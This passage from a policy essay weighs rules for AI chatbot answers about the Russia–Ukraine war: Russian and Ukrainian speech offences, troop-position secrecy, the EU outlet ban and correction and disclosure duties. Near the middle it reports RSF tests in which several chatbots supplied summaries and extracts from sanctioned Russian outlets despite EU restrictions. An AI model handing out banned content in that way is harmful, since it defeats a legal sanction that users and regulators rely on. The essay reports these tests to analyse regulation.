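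The requirement that a claim be manifestly false also matters more in a war than in an election. A judge could probably decide quickly that meat products do not contain dead soldiers, but nobody could safely rule within days on who holds a contested village. The front might move before anyone could.

### Ukraine's "like" case

Democracies at war also punish speech, and Ukraine's laws are a more realistic comparison for Russia's than an ideal statute would be. Article 436-2 of Ukraine's Criminal Code makes it a crime to justify or deny Russia's armed aggression or to glorify those who take part in it. Investigators have opened thousands of cases under it.

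In September 2023 Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld a one-year prison sentence for a 70-year-old pensioner who had "liked" a post on Odnoklassniki. The post was a biography of a Russian general, Sergey Kobylash, that covered his career, ranks and medals up to 2018 and did not mention the invasion. Judge Arkadii Bushchenko dissented, and the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group published his opinion (Bushchenko (2024), in *Behind bars for a "like"*).

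Much of the dissent would also apply to a Russian trial. The courts relied on a linguist from the security service, who found "glorification" in the post because it emphasised the general's rank, awards and achievements. Bushchenko objected that glorification is a legal question for judges, and that Ukrainian military intelligence had published the same facts on its website. The pensioner's click was on 2 April 2022, and military intelligence first published information about Kobylash's part in the invasion on 20 April, so she could hardly have learned of it from that source. The prosecution also said that Ukraine had blocked Odnoklassniki, which made it unclear how her click had reached the Ukrainian public that the law was meant to protect.

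Russia and Ukraine still differ in important ways. The statement that Russia committed aggression is true, and most members of the UN General Assembly voted in March 2022 to condemn the invasion as aggression. Ukraine was defending itself, and a judge on its highest court could publicly compare the conviction with Russian practice. But these differences did not help the pensioner, and a vague offence is still vague even if the official account is accurate.

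The linguist's criteria would be unworkable if applied to a chatbot. Almost any factual biography of a senior officer lists ranks, postings and medals. To avoid liability, a provider would have to refuse questions about Russian generals or attach a condemnation to every answer. This would leave a historian or a Ukrainian soldier trying to learn about an enemy commander worse off.

### Comparing the narrower rules

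Any rule on what AI systems say about wars needs an answer to four questions: who decides what is true, whether the state must show harm, whether an independent court can review the decision, and whether a provider can comply without refusing whole subjects. The table includes the Russian and Ukrainian offences for comparison. The entries for incitement, correction and disclosure describe how a legislature could design such rules.

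| Rule | Who decides what is true | Harm shown? | Independent review? | Can a provider comply without refusing the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Article 207.3 | In practice, the Defence Ministry | No | Not in practice | Only by giving the official account |
| Ukraine's Article 436-2 | Parliament settled who the aggressor is; an expert's view of "glorification" can be decisive | No | Yes, but it failed the pensioner | Hardly, since a plain biography can count |
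| Secrecy about troop positions | The army decides what is secret, not what is true | Yes, if limited to current positions | Yes, if judges can see the evidence | Yes |
| EU ban on named outlets | Nobody; EU governments choose the outlets | For the outlet, not for each item | Yes | Mostly, though the claims can survive |
| Incitement to violence | Usually irrelevant | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some mistakes |
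| Correction after notice | A court, if the two sides disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of state demands | Nobody | Not needed, as it bans nothing | Needed for secrecy exceptions | Yes |

### Troop positions and incitement

The strongest security justification is for keeping troop positions secret, because an accurate location can get soldiers killed within the hour. Ukraine's Article 114-2, added by parliament in March 2022, punishes people who reveal where Ukrainian forces are if the information identifies the place and the military has not already released it. These conditions are far more precise than "discrediting", and a court can check both.

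Chatbots add a difficulty because they can work out a location that nobody has published. A user might upload a photograph of an air-defence unit and ask where it was taken. A provider can block that request and still let the chatbot discuss the war's causes, battles and civilian deaths.

The danger is that a government will define secrets too broadly. Russia's Defence Ministry told Aleksandra Skochilenko's lawyer that the number of Russian dead was secret, so a broad secrecy rule could suppress the same statements as the "fakes" law. A justified version would cover current positions and planned movements, expire after a short time, and exclude casualty totals and evidence of crimes. In its guidance, the UN Committee similarly warns states against using secrecy laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm security.

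A ban on incitement is also easy to defend in principle. Because it concerns calls to violence, a court can apply it without adopting an official history of the war. The court does have to consider how likely the words are to cause harm. A provider can refuse to write a call to kill prisoners and still explain what the Geneva Conventions require.

The mistakes would come from ignoring context, which the European Court of Human Rights faulted Russia's courts for doing in Dmytro Gordon's case. A crude filter would do the same, and might block a student who asked what Gordon had said. The offence should therefore depend on what the answer urges the user to do. Such a rule would do little about false claims, since a chatbot can deny a massacre without calling for another.

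### Banning named outlets

In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards* (Aswad, 2023) explains that social media companies also had to remove users' posts containing the banned broadcasts, and search engines could not show content from the outlets. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July in a case brought by RT France, RT's French branch. It found the ban consistent with European human-rights law and with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including the Covenant's duty to prohibit propaganda for war. The court also took into account that the ban was temporary and that RT France could still carry out research and interviews.

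This approach spares officials from ruling on each statement, and a provider can follow a list of names much more easily than a ban on "knowingly false" claims. But it also blocks true statements along with false ones, and users can no longer easily check what Russian state media are telling Russians. Any government can use the same approach. Soon after the EU ban, Roskomnadzor blocked the BBC's Russian service and Deutsche Welle. The EU ban differs mainly in the General Court's review and the reasons the EU had to give for each outlet, so a country without independent courts could copy the ban without that safeguard.

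The UN Committee is also less favourable to such bans than the General Court was. In its guidance, it says restrictions should generally concern specific content and that generic bans on particular sites are incompatible with Article 19(3).

It is still unclear how the EU ban applies to chatbots. According to Science Feedback, the European Commission stated in May 2024 that the ban covers content-sharing platforms and search engines. Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify how it applies to chatbot answers. If other courts adopt the Munich view that a generated summary is the provider's own statement, a provider could argue that a paraphrase of an RT article is no longer RT's content, though a link or a copied passage would be harder to defend.

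Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets in June and August 2026. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word extracts. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) says some did so after opening web pages that described the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe supplied content after repeated requests. Meta AI refused, which shows that a chatbot can comply with the ban. Because RSF asked for the outlets by name, its tests show that people can use chatbots to get around the ban, but not that chatbots push RT on people who ask about the war.

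Blocking outlets may also fail to keep their claims out of chatbots' answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. Agreement with the false claims hardly changed (10 answers against 13), although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The same story can reach a model through a site that is not on the list. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes one such route, and UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds* reports that most of the sanctioned sites remain accessible in the EU. An outlet ban may be justified as a sanction on a state's propaganda organisation, but there is little evidence that it makes chatbots accurate.

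### Correction after notice

A duty to correct false answers would begin when someone sends the provider evidence that its chatbot keeps making a false claim. The provider would have a set time to check the evidence and either fix the answer or explain why it disagreed. If the complainant persisted, an independent court would decide, and the provider would face a penalty only if it refused to obey the court. The duty would follow the reasoning in the Munich and Delaware cases but extend it to false claims that don't name anyone.

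The process under Russia's Article 13.41 also begins with a notice, but a prosecutor's assertion is enough. Under a justified rule, a defence ministry could complain like anyone else, but its denial would be weighed against other evidence. A Russian court applying that standard to Igor Orlovsky would have had to consider the UN reports.

The rule should also let providers correct a claim by attributing it to its source. For Volnoye, the chatbot could say that Russia's Defence Ministry claims control of the village and that nobody independent has confirmed it. The chatbot could then still discuss the subject, and a judge would not have to keep track of the front line. For a well-documented event such as the killings in Bucha, the court could ask for more, since a chatbot that gives denials the same weight as proof also misleads its users.

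Such a rule would have two practical weaknesses. People are bad at noticing inaccurate claims, so few users would complain, and enforcement would depend on researchers, journalists and survivors' groups. An AI system might also still repeat a false claim occasionally after being corrected, so a court would need repeated tests to know whether the correction had worked, and should not treat a single recurrence as defiance.

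### Disclosure of state demands

The persuasion research suggests that the worst risk is a hidden instruction that slants answers for everyone. A disclosure rule would require providers to publish any government demand to change what their systems say about a war, and what they changed in response. It would cover informal requests as well as legal orders, because a phone call from an official can be as effective as a fine. It would also cover tests like Russia's and China's that require particular answers about the war to pass.

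This is the easiest of these rules to justify because it bans no statements and does not let officials decide what is true. Providers could comply without refusing any questions. A government with a genuine secret, such as a military unit's position, could ask a court to delay publication. Users would learn when an answer had been changed under pressure, which they currently have almost no way to discover.

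Disclosing a government's demand to change an AI system's answers does not by itself correct them, and the governments whose demands most need disclosing are the least likely to require it. Other countries could require disclosure from any provider that operates in their market, whichever government made the demand. That would work reasonably well for Google, which has received Russian demands and has a large business elsewhere, but much less well for Yandex, whose Russian users most need to know why Alice's answers about Bucha changed.
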